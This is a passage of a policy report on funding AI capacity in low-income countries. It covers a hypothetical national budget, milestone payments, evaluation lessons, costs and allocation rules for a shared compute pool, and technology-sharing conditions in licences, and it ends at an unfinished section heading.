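Suppose a tier 0 country of 8 million people gets the lower sum for four years. It has an unreliable power grid and one university that teaches computer science. The prices below are rough assumptions for 2026, and actual prices will vary a lot between countries.

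| Item | Assumption | Four-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Staff time, travel and public consultation | $0.5m |
| National AI centre | 25 staff at $40,000 a year, with overheads | $4.0m |
| Training | 60 master's degrees at $25,000, and short courses for 2,000 officials, nurses and teachers at $500 | $2.5m |
| Data | 3,000 hours of transcribed speech at $200 an hour, and $2.4m to digitise farm and health records | $3.0m |
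| Local compute | Two eight-chip servers at $450,000, $1.1m for solar power, batteries and cooling, and $300,000 a year to run them | $3.2m |
| Rented compute | 400,000 chip-hours at $3 | $1.2m |
| Adapting and testing models | Fine-tuning, tests by native speakers, security checks | $1.1m |
| Two public services | $500,000 each to build and $250,000 a year each to run | $3.0m |
| Independent evaluation | About 5% | $1.0m |
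| Fees and reserve | About 7% | $1.5m |
| Total | | $21.0m |

$21 million would buy a modest version of the minimum capacity. The two services might be crop advice by telephone and a tool to help nurses decide which patients need a doctor. Both should work with a poor connection or none, because about two billion people were still offline in 2026, according to Boechat. Some tasks can already be done offline. Mozilla mentions a model that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone without a signal.

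The local servers are the worst value in the table. If they are in use half the time for four years, they supply about 280,000 chip-hours at roughly $11 each, compared with $3 for a rented chip-hour. Even if they ran constantly, each hour would cost nearly $6. A country might still want a small machine for confidential records, internet outages and training its engineers. But it should rent most of its computing time or share a data centre with its neighbours. Guterres likewise suggests that the lowest tiers have a little local capacity, supplemented by cloud services.

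With $63 million the country could add languages, services and internet connections for schools and clinics. It still couldn't fix the power grid or train a leading model. A fully equipped AI data centre costs about $50 million per megawatt, by a common industry estimate, so the whole sum would buy little more than one megawatt. The largest sites under construction run to a thousand megawatts or more. Basic internet connections can also use up the money. The East Micronesia undersea cable, which serves three Pacific states, was priced at about $95 million.

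When the grant ends, the country would need about $2.1 million a year, or 26 cents per person, to keep the centre, the computing and the two services going. The sum is small, but it would have to come from a finance ministry that did not choose to take on the expense.

### From national plan to last payment

If the fund paid out as the AIDS fund does, a national committee in the imaginary country would first write a plan naming the problems AI should help with. If the committee started with the $21 million and then looked for ways to spend it, it would probably write a plan to buy servers.

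An independent technical panel would then review the application. Velasco and colleagues associate independent review bodies, insulated from politics, with the more effective funds. For AI, the reviewers should ask practical questions, such as which ministry owns the health records, whether it has agreed to release them, and who will pay the electricity bill in year five. FAIR Forward found in several projects that getting access to government data took much longer than expected, or that the data did not exist. It now advises securing access before a project starts.

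If the panel approves, the steering committee makes the award and the fund pays in stages. A/79/966 leaves the milestones open. A reasonable schedule might look like this:

| Payment | What the country has to show first | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| $3m on approval | Signed agreements to release data, and a named ministry to run each service | Technical panel |
| $8m after nine months | An open AI centre, half its staff in post, and open bidding for equipment | Auditors |
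| $6m after two years | An adapted model that passes tests in local languages | Outside testers, with questions the developers have not seen |
| $4m after three years | Both services in regular use, with local staff maintaining them | Evaluators, from usage records and visits |

The first two payments depend on steps that the government largely controls, and the other $10 million depends on results. If all the money depended on results, a tier 0 government would have to finance three years of work before the service worked and it was paid, which it cannot do. Velasco and colleagues expect performance-linked finance to become viable once projects have clearer milestones, which a country starting from nothing will not have. A fund that ties payments to milestones, as Guterres suggests, therefore needs to pay some money in advance, and it should visit a country that misses a target before cutting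 its payments.

Paying for results also encourages people to exaggerate them. Gavi used to pay countries $20 for each additional child they vaccinated. In a 2008 study in *The Lancet*, Lim and colleagues compared official counts with household surveys and found that countries had reported 13.9 million additional children, while the surveys indicated about 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, nearly twice what the survey figures justified. Some of the gap may have come from poor record-keeping, but an AI fund that pays per trained specialist or per user should expect inflated reports and do its own count.

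Guterres recommends an annual public report on changes in AI capability and their effects on development, with independent evaluation while projects are still running. His own report includes the kind of figure to avoid, crediting a German training course for officials with the fact that over 87% of graduates "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. Governments, rather than individual graduates, implement national strategies, and without a comparison group nobody knows how many of those governments would have done so anyway.

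### What a climate programme achieved

The closest well-documented precedent is the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN), a UN service that sends experts to developing countries to help them choose and adopt climate technology. A government office in each country submits requests for this help. UNFCCC's *Report on the third independent review of the effective implementation* (2026) covers 2021 to 2025. For the review, the consultants Ernst & Young read documents, interviewed 22 people and surveyed national offices, network members and local beneficiaries.

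National offices and beneficiaries both rated the technical assistance 3.2 out of 4 on average. The programme completed 147 assistance projects in five years, close to its target of 30 a year. It trained 3,067 people in 2025, up from 889 in 2021. It also helped countries produce 68 policies, laws, plans and similar documents in one year, when its target was ten.

Much less is known about what happened after projects finished. The reviewers found that the programme seldom evaluated finished projects, partly because it lacked staff and money. An earlier review had called for something like a follow-up impact assessment form in 2021, but a form appeared only in 2024 and reached the pilot stage in 2025. Introductions between countries and technology suppliers usually went no further, and few projects led to larger investments. The one better result came from a joint programme with the Adaptation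 Fund, which supported 25 pilot projects in 23 countries and led to $17 million in funding to expand such work.

Satisfaction is a weak measure, because people who get free help tend to be polite about it and may want more. The count of 68 documents is weaker still, because it could reflect changes in government policy or consultants' reports that nobody read. Beating the target almost sevenfold suggests that it was too low to be useful.

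The most worrying finding for an AI fund is that in some cases help arrived so late that the country no longer needed it. Procurement problems, staff shortages and changes of leadership all contributed to the delays. AI changes faster than climate technology, so a two-year wait would leave a country with advice about models that no one uses any more. The national offices also overwhelmingly said that they lacked the money to do their job, which is a good argument for including the AI centre's salaries in the grant.

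The UN Environment Programme, which hosts the service, designed a stronger evaluation of its own. As CTCN (2025) described it, the evaluators would examine 22 assistance projects and visit six countries, with 124 interviews in those countries and 44 at global level. They would test whether the programme was progressing as planned and also use "outcome harvesting", which means looking for changes in a country and working backwards to find their causes. An AI fund should use outcome harvesting too, because it can reveal failures and side effects that a programme's own targets leave out.

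### What rich countries count as transfer

Article 66.2 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement on intellectual property, already obliges developed members to give their companies and institutions incentives to transfer technology to least developed members. The aim is to help those countries "create a sound and viable technological base". The article does not define technology transfer or set an amount, and a government can comply by offering the incentives even if no technology is transferred.

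Since 2003 the developed members have had to report every year on what they do. In a 2008 study, policy researcher Suerie Moon counted 292 programmes and policies in the reports from 1999 to 2007. Only 31% targeted least developed WTO members, and only 22% both targeted those countries and involved technology transfer, or about 64 in nine years from all the reporting countries. Some governments rarely or never reported.

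Moon measured what governments listed, not how much technology arrived. But governments had every reason to list their best examples, so her figures probably make them look better than they were. The threat of enforcement is also weak. The only least developed country known to have brought any WTO case is Bangladesh, in 2004, over Indian duties on batteries.

An AI fund that let donors describe their own contributions would get similar lists, with trade missions and conference travel counted as "technology transfer". The fund could avoid most of this by defining in advance what counts and asking recipients to confirm that they received it. Whether a duty on developers would work better than one on their governments is a question for licence design.

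### A programme now starting in Africa

The "AI 10 Billion" initiative, which the African Development Bank and UNDP launched in Nairobi in February 2026, may soon provide more direct evidence. The plan is to expand it from the first five countries to 20 by the end of 2027 (UNDP, 2026).

In each country, the partners will first analyse where AI could raise productivity, then prepare public and private projects for financing, and finally bring governments and investors together to pay for them. Likely projects include advice for farmers in their own languages, credit tools for market traders and support for decisions in clinics.

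The name refers to $1 billion a year for ten years, but the partners speak of "orchestrating" this money. Most of it would have to come from other investors and governments, so the initiative is not a $10 billion grant fund. The partners say it can contribute to 25 million jobs, or $400 of investment per job. That is far too little to create a job in most places, so the estimate must assume a great deal of growth that the initiative would not pay for.

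The plan suits countries that already have projects an investor might want. For a tier 0 country, project preparation may be the most useful part, since private investors will mostly stay away whatever the analysis finds. The initiative has no results yet. It would be worth recording now what the first five countries can do and choosing similar countries from the later group for comparison, because by 2028 it will be too late to reconstruct that baseline.

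### Failures an evaluator can catch

Brain drain is fairly easy to measure if the fund keeps in touch with its trainees. An evaluator should ask them after one, three and five years where they live and whether they work with AI. In the budget above, 60 master's degrees cost $1.5 million, or $25,000 each. If 36 of the graduates emigrate, the cost per graduate still in the country is $62,500. Comparing the graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place would show whether the degree itself made people leave.

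Emigration can leave a country with more skilled workers. Abarcar and Theoharides studied nurses in the Philippines and found that when the United States let more of them in, the prospect of going abroad drew so many students into nursing that about nine additional nurses qualified for each one who left. But the Philippines had nursing schools that could expand, and a tier 0 country may have no AI degree. Guterres suggests incentives for graduates to stay and ways for experts abroad to help. Scholarships could also become loans if graduates leave within three years, although collecting the debt overseas would be difficult.

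Tied aid is aid that the recipient must spend on the donor's own suppliers. Older research for the OECD put the extra cost at 15% to 30%, which would add about $660,000 to $1.3 million to the $4.4 million of compute in the budget. The evaluator can calculate the share of contracts that went to firms from donor countries and compare the prices with open quotations. A high share proves little on its own, because those countries make most of the equipment. The evaluator can learn more by asking another company what it would charge to take over the system. If nobody can take it over without starting again, the country depends on the original supplier.

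Open-source software makes it easier to change suppliers, but donors' rules can make it harder to require. FAIR Forward wanted an open-source soil-monitoring model so that its partner country could maintain the system without the original contractor. Requiring open source risked looking like a restriction on the market under German procurement law, so the team had to justify it in detail for that project. An AI fund could write the justification once and use it in every contract.

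The most common failure may be a project that fulfils its contract but produces nothing that lasts. FAIR Forward ran hackathons, short competitions to build something with a dataset, and found that they rarely led to lasting products, even when the team had spent a lot of time on the research question and involved senior officials. In another project, the contractor kept an application running for free after its contract ended, but the application was later shut down in a disorderly way. FAIR Forward had better results when it built a tool with a national space agency, which had the engineers to run it. FAIR Forward is describing its own work, so its admissions of failure deserve more trust than its reports of success.

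An evaluator can test whether the local team is able to run the service alone by giving it a fresh server, the documentation and some new data, then asking it to restart the service and retrain the model without the contractor's help. If the team can't, the fund has paid for an output and transferred very little. Usage records should also show whether nurses or farmers still use the service when no donor is visiting. Both checks are best done a year or more after the last payment. The fund may have closed by then, so it has to set aside the evaluator's fee at the start.

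## Building and sharing out a compute pool

The local servers in the $21 million country budget were poor value, partly because they would sit idle half the time. Countries that share machines can keep them busier. But unlike a country that rents on its own, they have to agree on where to put the machines and whose jobs run first.

### What $300 million a year would buy

Suppose the fund spends $300 million a year on computing, a little under a third of its budget. At $3 per chip-hour (one AI chip for one hour), that buys 100 million chip-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is enough to run about 11,400 chips day and night.

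Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training job typically achieves around 40% of that. One chip-hour therefore provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is roughly 350 million chip-hours. The pool would need three and a half years and more than $1 billion to train a model like Grok 4, which is now well over a year old, and the leading developers' training runs have grown since. The pool could train a smaller model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model in 2024, not counting earlier experiments.

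States that want a frontier model of their own would need a much bigger pool. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* cites more than €20 billion of existing and planned European capacity, and argues that middle powers acting together can still afford the cost, but won't be able to for long.

Fine-tuning a model for one language takes far less compute. Training needs about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 70 billion weights and 5 billion tokens of text would therefore need 2.1 × 10²¹ operations, or about 1,500 chip-hours. Budgeting for ten attempts, since the first ones usually go wrong, brings the cost to about $45,000. The pool could pay for more than 6,000 such projects a year, nearly one for every living language. Most of those languages have nowhere near 5 billion tokens of digital text, so data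 would limit the projects long before compute did.

A chatbot needs computing for as long as people use it. Suppose 10 million people each send a national health chatbot ten messages a month, and each answer is 500 tokens long. That comes to 600 billion tokens a year. If one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second while serving many users at once, the answers take about 167,000 chip-hours, or 19 chips running all year. But people ask more questions in the evening or during an epidemic, and they need answers promptly. If the service always keeps three times the average capacity running, it needs 57 chips and costs $1.5 million a year. It could cost twice that in languages that models split into more tokens than English.

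| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 | Share of one year's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model like Grok 4 | 350 million | $1,050m | 350% |
| Final training run of a model like DeepSeek V3 | 2.8 million | $8.4m | 2.8% |
| National health chatbot for a year | 500,000 | $1.5m | 0.5% |
| Fine-tuning for one language, ten attempts | 15,000 | $45,000 | 0.015% |

The pool is much too small for frontier AI, but it may provide more computing than its first users need. At India's AI summit in February 2026, the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau put Africa's needs at 2.5 million GPU-hours (hours on a graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip) a year, rising to 7.5 million over three years, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Africa has about 5% of what she says it needs. At $3 an hour, the initial 2.5 million hours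 would cost $7.5 million.

Researchers in France ask for far more. GENCI, the agency that allocates time on the national supercomputers, handled 2,489 applications in 2025, for a total of 171 million GPU-hours. These are requests, and people who get computing free tend to ask for a lot. Gitau's figure probably reflects what African teams could use soon, and it would surely grow if there were more teams. Still, the gap is a good reason to start with perhaps 10 million chip-hours a year, for $30 million, and buy more when users have used them up.

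### Renting or owning the chips

Buying the same 11,400 chips costs more at first but may cost less later. At the country budget's price of $450,000 for an eight-chip server, the chips would cost about $640 million. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server's power, so the centre needs 16 megawatts. The building and power supply might add $160 million. Electricity, repairs and staff could cost $45 million a year, including about $14 million for electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

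The cost of each chip-hour used depends on how long the chips last and how busy they are. The table spreads the cost of the building over 16 years and leaves out interest, which would raise the cost of owning.

| Chips replaced after | 90% in use | 60% in use | 30% in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.98 | $4.47 | $8.94 |
| 4 years | $2.39 | $3.58 | $7.17 |
| 5 years | $2.03 | $3.05 | $6.10 |

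Owning is cheaper than renting at $3 only if the machines are in use most of the time and stay useful for four or five years. At 30% use, owning costs at least twice as much. Martin Tisné, the founder of Current AI, warned the Indian session about "white elephant" data centres that stand idle for lack of local data, suitable models or skilled people.

Chips usually still work after four years, but newer ones do more computing for the same electricity. Old chips are good enough for fine-tuning a model or running a chatbot, so a pool for poor countries could reasonably keep them longer than a leading developer would. But the pool would eventually need another $640 million for new chips, possibly after a temporary fund had closed.

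Dependable contracts and data laws would matter more than cheap electricity in choosing a site for the pool. In *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) models trade in computing among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is similar everywhere. Modest problems with regulation, finance or trust can cancel the saving from cheap power.

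### Four designs

| | One joint centre | Regional centres | Share of donors' machines | Cloud credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 million chip-hours a year | About $800m to build and $45m a year to run, plus new chips | Somewhat more, because each site needs staff and spare parts | Little new spending, but donors give up the time | $300m a year |
| Time to start | Two to four years | The same, or less where a centre exists | Months | Weeks |
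| Who has control | The members' board, on the host's soil | Each host, under common rules | The donor | The cloud company |
| Energy | 16 megawatts in one place | About 3 megawatts at each of five sites | The donor's existing supply | The company's existing supply |
| Where users' data goes | The host country | Often the user's own region | The donor country | A region the buyer picks, if the company has a data centre there |
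| If a donor withdraws | The machines stay, but someone else must pay to run them | The same, though one site may close while others carry on | Access ends | Access lasts until the prepaid hours run out |
| If an export rule changes | Installed chips keep working, but replacements may not arrive | The effect depends on the host | No chips cross a border, but remote use may need permission | The company may have to close accounts |

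A joint centre is the only one of these designs that gives members a large machine of their own, which they would need to train a sizeable model from scratch. It also gives the host government a great deal of power over the other members. Whatever the voting rules, the host can refuse visas to engineers or give its own ministries priority in an emergency.

Export rules can change in less time than it takes to build a data centre. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could import. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule. Anyone planning a centre would have had to rethink their chip order twice in four months. American lawmakers have also proposed controls on using chips remotely, which could cut off cloud credits and donated computing time even if chip shipments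 continued.

Europe has the largest network of regional centres. Pelegrin (2026) counts 19 "AI Factories" and 13 smaller "antennas", which have mobilised €2.6 billion and will operate as one federation. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, shares the cost with the host countries. It pays part of the purchase price, plus 50% of the running costs of the largest machines and 35% for mid-sized ones, according to Axner (2026). For the much larger "gigafactories" now planned, the host state must commit its share before the call for bids opens (EuroHPC JU, *FAQs AI Gigafactories*). A least developed country could hardly commit that money, so a global fund would have to cover nearly all the costs or place its centres in middle-income countries.

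South Africa is one candidate. It already shares a state-owned computing centre with its neighbours, according to SAIIA's *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from a South African research institute that favours pooling compute by region. Extending a centre that already has engineers and users is cheaper and less risky than building a new one. A network of centres needs central scheduling because, if users can choose freely, most will pick the fastest site, and its queue will grow while machines elsewhere stand idle.

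Donors could reserve time on their own machines much sooner. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has about 24,000 AI chips. Five per cent of its time would be about 10 million chip-hours a year, four times what Gitau says Africa needs now. The idea is plausible, since Gitau described talks with UNDP in Italy about 1.5 million hours.

However, most European machines are closed to the countries a fund would help. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*, EuroHPC's AI call for science is open only to organisations in member states and in countries associated with the EU's research programme, which excludes nearly all of Africa. KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, argues that European start-ups, small firms and researchers should also get first access to the gigafactories, because taxpayers are financing them to make Europe more competitive. A donor government that shared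 this capacity abroad would have to overrule its own industry whenever the machines were full.

Countries can share compute over long distances for fine-tuning, which can run anywhere, and for producing written answers, since users are unlikely to notice an extra tenth of a second in an answer that takes several seconds. At the Indian session, Shaun Seow of the Philanthropy Asia Alliance called it impractical to share compute between India and Indonesia because signals take 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay would be a serious problem for splitting one training job between the two countries, but not for these other uses.

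Laws on where data may go are harder to get around. Many countries require companies to process certain data, such as health records, within their borders. A ministry could still fine-tune its model abroad on published medical guidance, then run it on a small local server so that patients' questions stay in the country.

The pool should probably start with cloud credits and donated computing time, which would show who uses it and for what, and build regional centres only where the machines would be busy. The risk is that the temporary arrangement becomes permanent and the members never own any machines.

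### Deciding who gets the time

*Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) reports on a Duke University meeting about sharing compute in the Global South. Speakers thought a multinational pool would need stated priorities and rules on membership, contributions, allocation and disputes. Without them, the biggest contributors could dictate how the compute is shared.

The first decision is who can apply. A pool open only to universities and ministries is easy to defend, but it may produce research that nobody turns into a service. Admitting companies brings what the Ada Lovelace Institute calls value capture, where public investment mainly benefits private interests. A pool could admit small local firms on condition that they publish part of what they make, such as a dataset.

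Three common ways to choose among eligible applicants are order of arrival, a quota for each country, and merit judged by expert reviewers. In this hypothetical round, the pool has 10,000 chip-hours to give, and five applicants request 20,000 in total. The quota is 2,500 hours for each of the four countries.

| Applicants in order of arrival | Hours requested | Reviewers' score out of 10 | First come, first served | Country quota | Merit |
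|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan start-up, customer service | 5,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenyan university, maize disease | 4,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Malawian health ministry, tool for nurses | 3,000 | 7 | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Brazilian university, dengue forecasts | 6,000 | 9 | 0 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| Lao university, speech recognition | 2,000 | 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Hours given out | | | 9,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

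Under first come, first served, only one country gets any hours. Half the hours go to the lowest-scoring project, and 1,000 are left over because no remaining request fits. The quota gives hours to all four countries, with Kenya choosing its university over the start-up. But Brazil's team gets 2,500 hours for a job that needs 6,000, and a half-trained model may be useless. Allocating by merit uses every hour but leaves Malawi and Laos with nothing. Reviewers also tend to favor experienced applicants, so the same universities might keep winning over many rounds.

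A mixed rule could reserve half the hours for the least developed countries and award the rest on merit. Malawi and Laos would then get all the hours they asked for, leaving 5,000. Brazil's project is the best on the list, but it needs more hours than that, so it would have to wait for the next round. The Kenyan university would get 4,000 hours, and 1,000 would be left for small trials. Delaying the best project is a real drawback, but a fund for the least prepared countries should accept it.

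Prices can discourage frivolous requests. A start-up that pays $1 an hour will hesitate to ask for 5,000 hours it may not need. But the same price could shut out a public university that has no dollars or no budget line for computing, so the pool could charge companies and give each public body a free allowance.

Even after the awards, users compete for places in the queue. Scheduling software relies on what users say they need, and Zachariadis (2026) points out in *FAIR Compute* that many ask for more than that. A researcher whose job takes four hours may reserve twelve in case something goes wrong, so other users wait while the chips may stand idle for eight. Users would have less reason to do this if the pool charged for reserved time or gave those with close estimates priority next time.

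Users could also misuse free computing for profit. At $3 an hour, a user could resell an allocation of 50,000 chip-hours for $150,000, or use it to mine cryptocurrency. Enforcing a resale ban requires accounts tied to named people and projects, with logs of what they run. The ban should still let users give back hours for others to use, without payment. A start-up that sells a chatbot running on free chips is harder to judge, because it is in a sense reselling computing but is also the kind of business the pool is meant to support. Limiting the share of free hours that can serve paying customers would be easier to enforce than banning such use. Screening for dangerous uses is a separate task for the safety rules.

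### How existing pools share out time

EuroHPC uses different rules for small and large requests. According to a presentation by Wood, newcomers can get 5,000 GPU-hours of "Playground" access, with an answer within two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a "Fast Lane" for start-ups and small firms that need up to 50,000 hours over at most three months, who get an answer within four working days. Both routes are first come, first served. Larger requests, for up to a year, go to peer review.

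This is a good system to copy. At $3 an hour, 5,000 hours are worth $15,000, which is too little to justify paying several experts to debate it. A million hours are worth $3 million, so careful review costs little by comparison.

EuroHPC's AI Grand Challenge gave four start-ups a total of 8 million GPU-hours and €1 million, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). The GPU-hours were more than three times what Gitau says the whole of Africa needs in a year.

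It is harder to say how fully Europe uses its machines. Axner reports that EuroHPC has awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, but users may run less than they were awarded. The total also cannot be converted into chip-hours, because a node is one server, which may hold several AI chips or none.

A chip can be counted as "in use" whenever a job occupies it, or only when it is computing. Computing centres mostly record how long a job occupied a machine, which is a poor measure of how hard the chips worked. Jeon and colleagues at Microsoft found in 2019 that chips occupied by jobs on one of the company's clusters were busy only about half the time. *Hardware Utilization*, from CINECA, the Italian centre that runs the Leonardo supercomputer, separates availability, allocation and utilisation. A pool should publish the same breakdown, because a donor who sees only the first two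 could assume that allocated chips were doing useful work.

The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation. Researchers and teachers based in the United States apply, and reviewers choose on merit. The pilot combines government supercomputers with gifts from companies, including pledges of $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. It has supported several hundred projects, but a federal task force estimated in 2023 that the full version would need $2.6 billion over six years. Since the richest country has so far built only a modest pool for its own scientists, a generous one for foreigners seems unlikely.

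India subsidises prices instead of owning most of the machines. Private companies supply the chips, the government pays up to 40% of the cost, and approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies pay the rest. The average price has been about 65 rupees an hour, or roughly 70 cents, far below the $3 used above. Suppliers have made more than 38,000 chips available, enough for 330 million chip-hours a year, though some of the chips may be idle.

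India also makes some large allocations to single companies. It allotted Sarvam AI, a company in Bengaluru, 4,096 chips for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours, to train a large model for Indian languages. A national government can favor one company this way and answer to its voters for the choice, but an international board would have to explain it to every country whose company lost.

The International Computation and AI Network is the closest existing model for donating computing time across borders. Switzerland launched it at Davos in January 2024 with the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. It offers researchers time on existing supercomputers, including Switzerland's Alps and Finland's LUMI, and its partners include Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers. It also provides expert help, which matters to teams that have never used a supercomputer. The network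 remains small, and its partners abroad depend on what the host institutions can spare.

None of these four schemes was designed for a service that must run every day. A six-month research grant suits fine-tuning a model but not running the health chatbot. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, recommends a public-interest compute strategy that covers running models as well as developing and fine-tuning them. To do this, the pool would need to reserve some of its chips for public services, under contracts of several years.

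### Last in the queue

A pool can have a fair rule for sharing and still have little to share, as COVAX did for much of 2021. Gavi, the World Health Organization and the vaccine coalition CEPI set it up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for all its members, with donors paying for 92 poorer economies. It planned to share doses in proportion to population until every country could cover 20% of its people.

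Rich countries backed COVAX but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, often earlier than COVAX and with more money. By the end of 2020, countries with about 16% of the world's people had reserved more than half the doses on order, while COVAX was still raising funds. COVAX relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India, and when infections surged in India in spring 2021, exports stopped for months. Meanwhile, Britain took about half a million doses from COVAX, as its membership allowed.

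COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not ship its billionth until January 2022. By then many doses were donations close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poor countries turned down more than 100 million of them.

A compute pool could fail in much the same way. The largest technology companies order chips years ahead and pay deposits. A fund that waits for annual pledges would order after them, and in a shortage it might get older chips that its donors no longer wanted. Any credits it held in dollars would also buy less computing time as prices rose. At $5 an hour, $300 million buys only 60 million chip-hours.

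Compute is harder to share than vaccines in one respect, because rich countries eventually had all the doses they could use but show no sign of reaching that point with AI chips. At the June 2025 UN internet governance meeting, OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf said that "everyone needs more", according to Digital Watch. A pool that depends on surplus compute may not get any for a very long time.

The pool would also have little bargaining power. Fabro Steibel of ITS Rio, who proposed the "GAVI for AI", told the same meeting that Gavi is responsible for more than a third of the vaccines bought in the world each year. A pool of 11,400 chips, by comparison, would have less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute. It could get the discount any large customer gets, but no manufacturer would change its plans to keep the pool as a customer.

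The pool can sign early and pay in advance. It should buy a fixed number of hours of compute from at least two suppliers, preferably under different governments, with a clause that stops them from moving its chips to a customer who pays more. The pool would overpay for fixed hours if prices fell, so it might buy half its hours that way and the rest at market prices. Donors could also promise not to draw on the pool while poorer members are waiting, a rule that COVAX lacked.

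### Whether the G20 could agree on a pool

Members of the G20, the group of large economies, have nearly all the world's AI compute, so an agreement among them would cover most possible donors. An Oxford paper of September 2026, *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20*, discusses the group's role in sharing that compute. A separate research project, described in Manifund's *Towards shared AI compute infrastructure*, set out to draft a legal framework for regional centres that several countries would jointly finance and govern.

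The T20, the G20's network of research institutes, has worked on the subject under two presidencies. In 2024 T20 Brasil published a proposal for a G20 agreement on compute governance, meant to make decisions about AI less unilateral. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI Capacity in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2025) suggests the smaller step of adopting a common method for valuing donated data, computing power and experts' time. Governments could do this before they agreed on a pool, and it would make donors' promises easier to compare.

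The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026, and a White House official said it would press members not to set up new AI oversight bodies before the leaders meet in Miami this December (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). A pool that only buys and shares out computing time need not oversee anyone, so it could fit within that position. But it would still need a board and eligibility rules, and a government that dislikes new institutions may object to it anyway.

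Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and may be more receptive. Its foreign ministry is working with Canada on an "equal compute network", with $10 million from Canada's development research agency. Spent entirely on renting chips at $3 an hour, that would buy 3.3 million chip-hours, more than Gitau's estimate of what Africa needs in a year.

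## Writing technology-sharing conditions into licences

A technology-sharing condition might make a company hand over a model it would rather keep, because the company accepts the condition in return for something it wants from a government, such as permission or money. A fund can pay for chips, training and datasets, and a compute pool can supply computing time, but neither can make a company share its model.

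No AI proposal is known to contain a worked-out technology-sharing clause for licences, though Bioni and colleagues come closest. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the TRIPS provisions on technology transfer as relevant experience for their mechanism, but those provisions bind governments, not developers. Anyone drafting a usable clause has to borrow from other fields, mainly mining and medicine.

### Three places to put the duty

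An operating licence is a regulator's permission to develop or deploy an AI system. A technology-sharing condition in the licence would bind every developer that needs one, including those that have never taken public money. Few countries license AI in this way yet. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how they might introduce licensing. Companies that now notify the government of a very large training run would later have to submit a risk assessment, then wait for approval, and finally obtain authorisation to release the model. Governments could stop a company that refused to comply from accumulating the chips it needed.

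Belfield's demands on developers concern safety and security, while an international agency would promote benefit sharing and states would join partly to get access to advanced chips. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) also proposes licences for higher-risk AI, but lists benefit sharing as a possible separate protocol. Keeping the two apart is sensible, because a regulator that could demand both safety and sharing might be tempted to approve a dangerous system if its developer shared generously.

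A public funding contract binds only developers that accept the money. The two sides agree the terms beforehand, and a court can enforce them. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) proposes five conditions that funders could write into any grant, loan, procurement contract or budget line for AI. Under two of them, the deployment budget would pay for independent evaluation, and the funder would secure publication rights before anyone had a reason to suppress the findings. The conditions mostly concern evaluation, but the same contracts could include a technology-sharing clause. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend contractual safeguards for public computing centres, along with open standards and workloads that users can move elsewhere.

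An intellectual-property licence is an owner's permission for someone else to use protected technology. A state laboratory that owns a patent or a model can license it to a company on condition that the company shares what it builds. A government can also issue a compulsory licence, which lets others use a private patent without the owner's consent in return for payment. Compulsory licences work fairly well for simple medicines, because the patent describes the invention and a competent factory can often work out the rest. They work badly for AI, because developers keep their weights and training methods secret, so others would have permission to use them but no access to them.

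The funding contract is the best place for a first attempt, because it needs no new regulator and the developer has agreed to it.

### How much public money is enough

Suppose a company spends $500 million, including $150 million of public money, on a medical model that reads scans and helps nurses decide which emergency patients to treat first.

| Public support | Amount | Should it count? |
|---|---|---|
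| Research grant | $70m | Yes |
| Time on a state-owned supercomputer, at full cost | $40m | Yes |
| Health ministry's advance payment for a product that does not exist yet | $15m | Yes, because it pays for development |
| Tax relief open to any company that does research | $25m | Probably not |

If all four rows count, the public share is 30%. It falls to 25% without the tax relief, and to 14% if only the grant counts. A company that wanted to avoid the duty would have good reason to dispute each row.

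Tax relief is the hardest form of public support to include, because a company usually claims it across all its projects and there is no contract in which to put a condition. Ordinary procurement should not count, since a hospital that buys a finished product is a customer. State-owned compute should count at full cost, although the developer will want to value it as low as possible.

The simplest threshold is any public money. American law uses it for inventions made with federal research funds, and it leaves little room for dispute. But a $1 million grant would then give outsiders rights over a $500 million system that the public had hardly paid for. A percentage threshold is fairer but easier to manipulate. If the $500 million project had $125 million of counted support and the threshold were 20%, the company could escape the conditions by charging the project a little over $125 million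 in extra overheads, which would raise the total above $625 million. Applying the conditions whenever support reaches either the percentage or a fixed sum would prevent this.

### Which systems are high-risk

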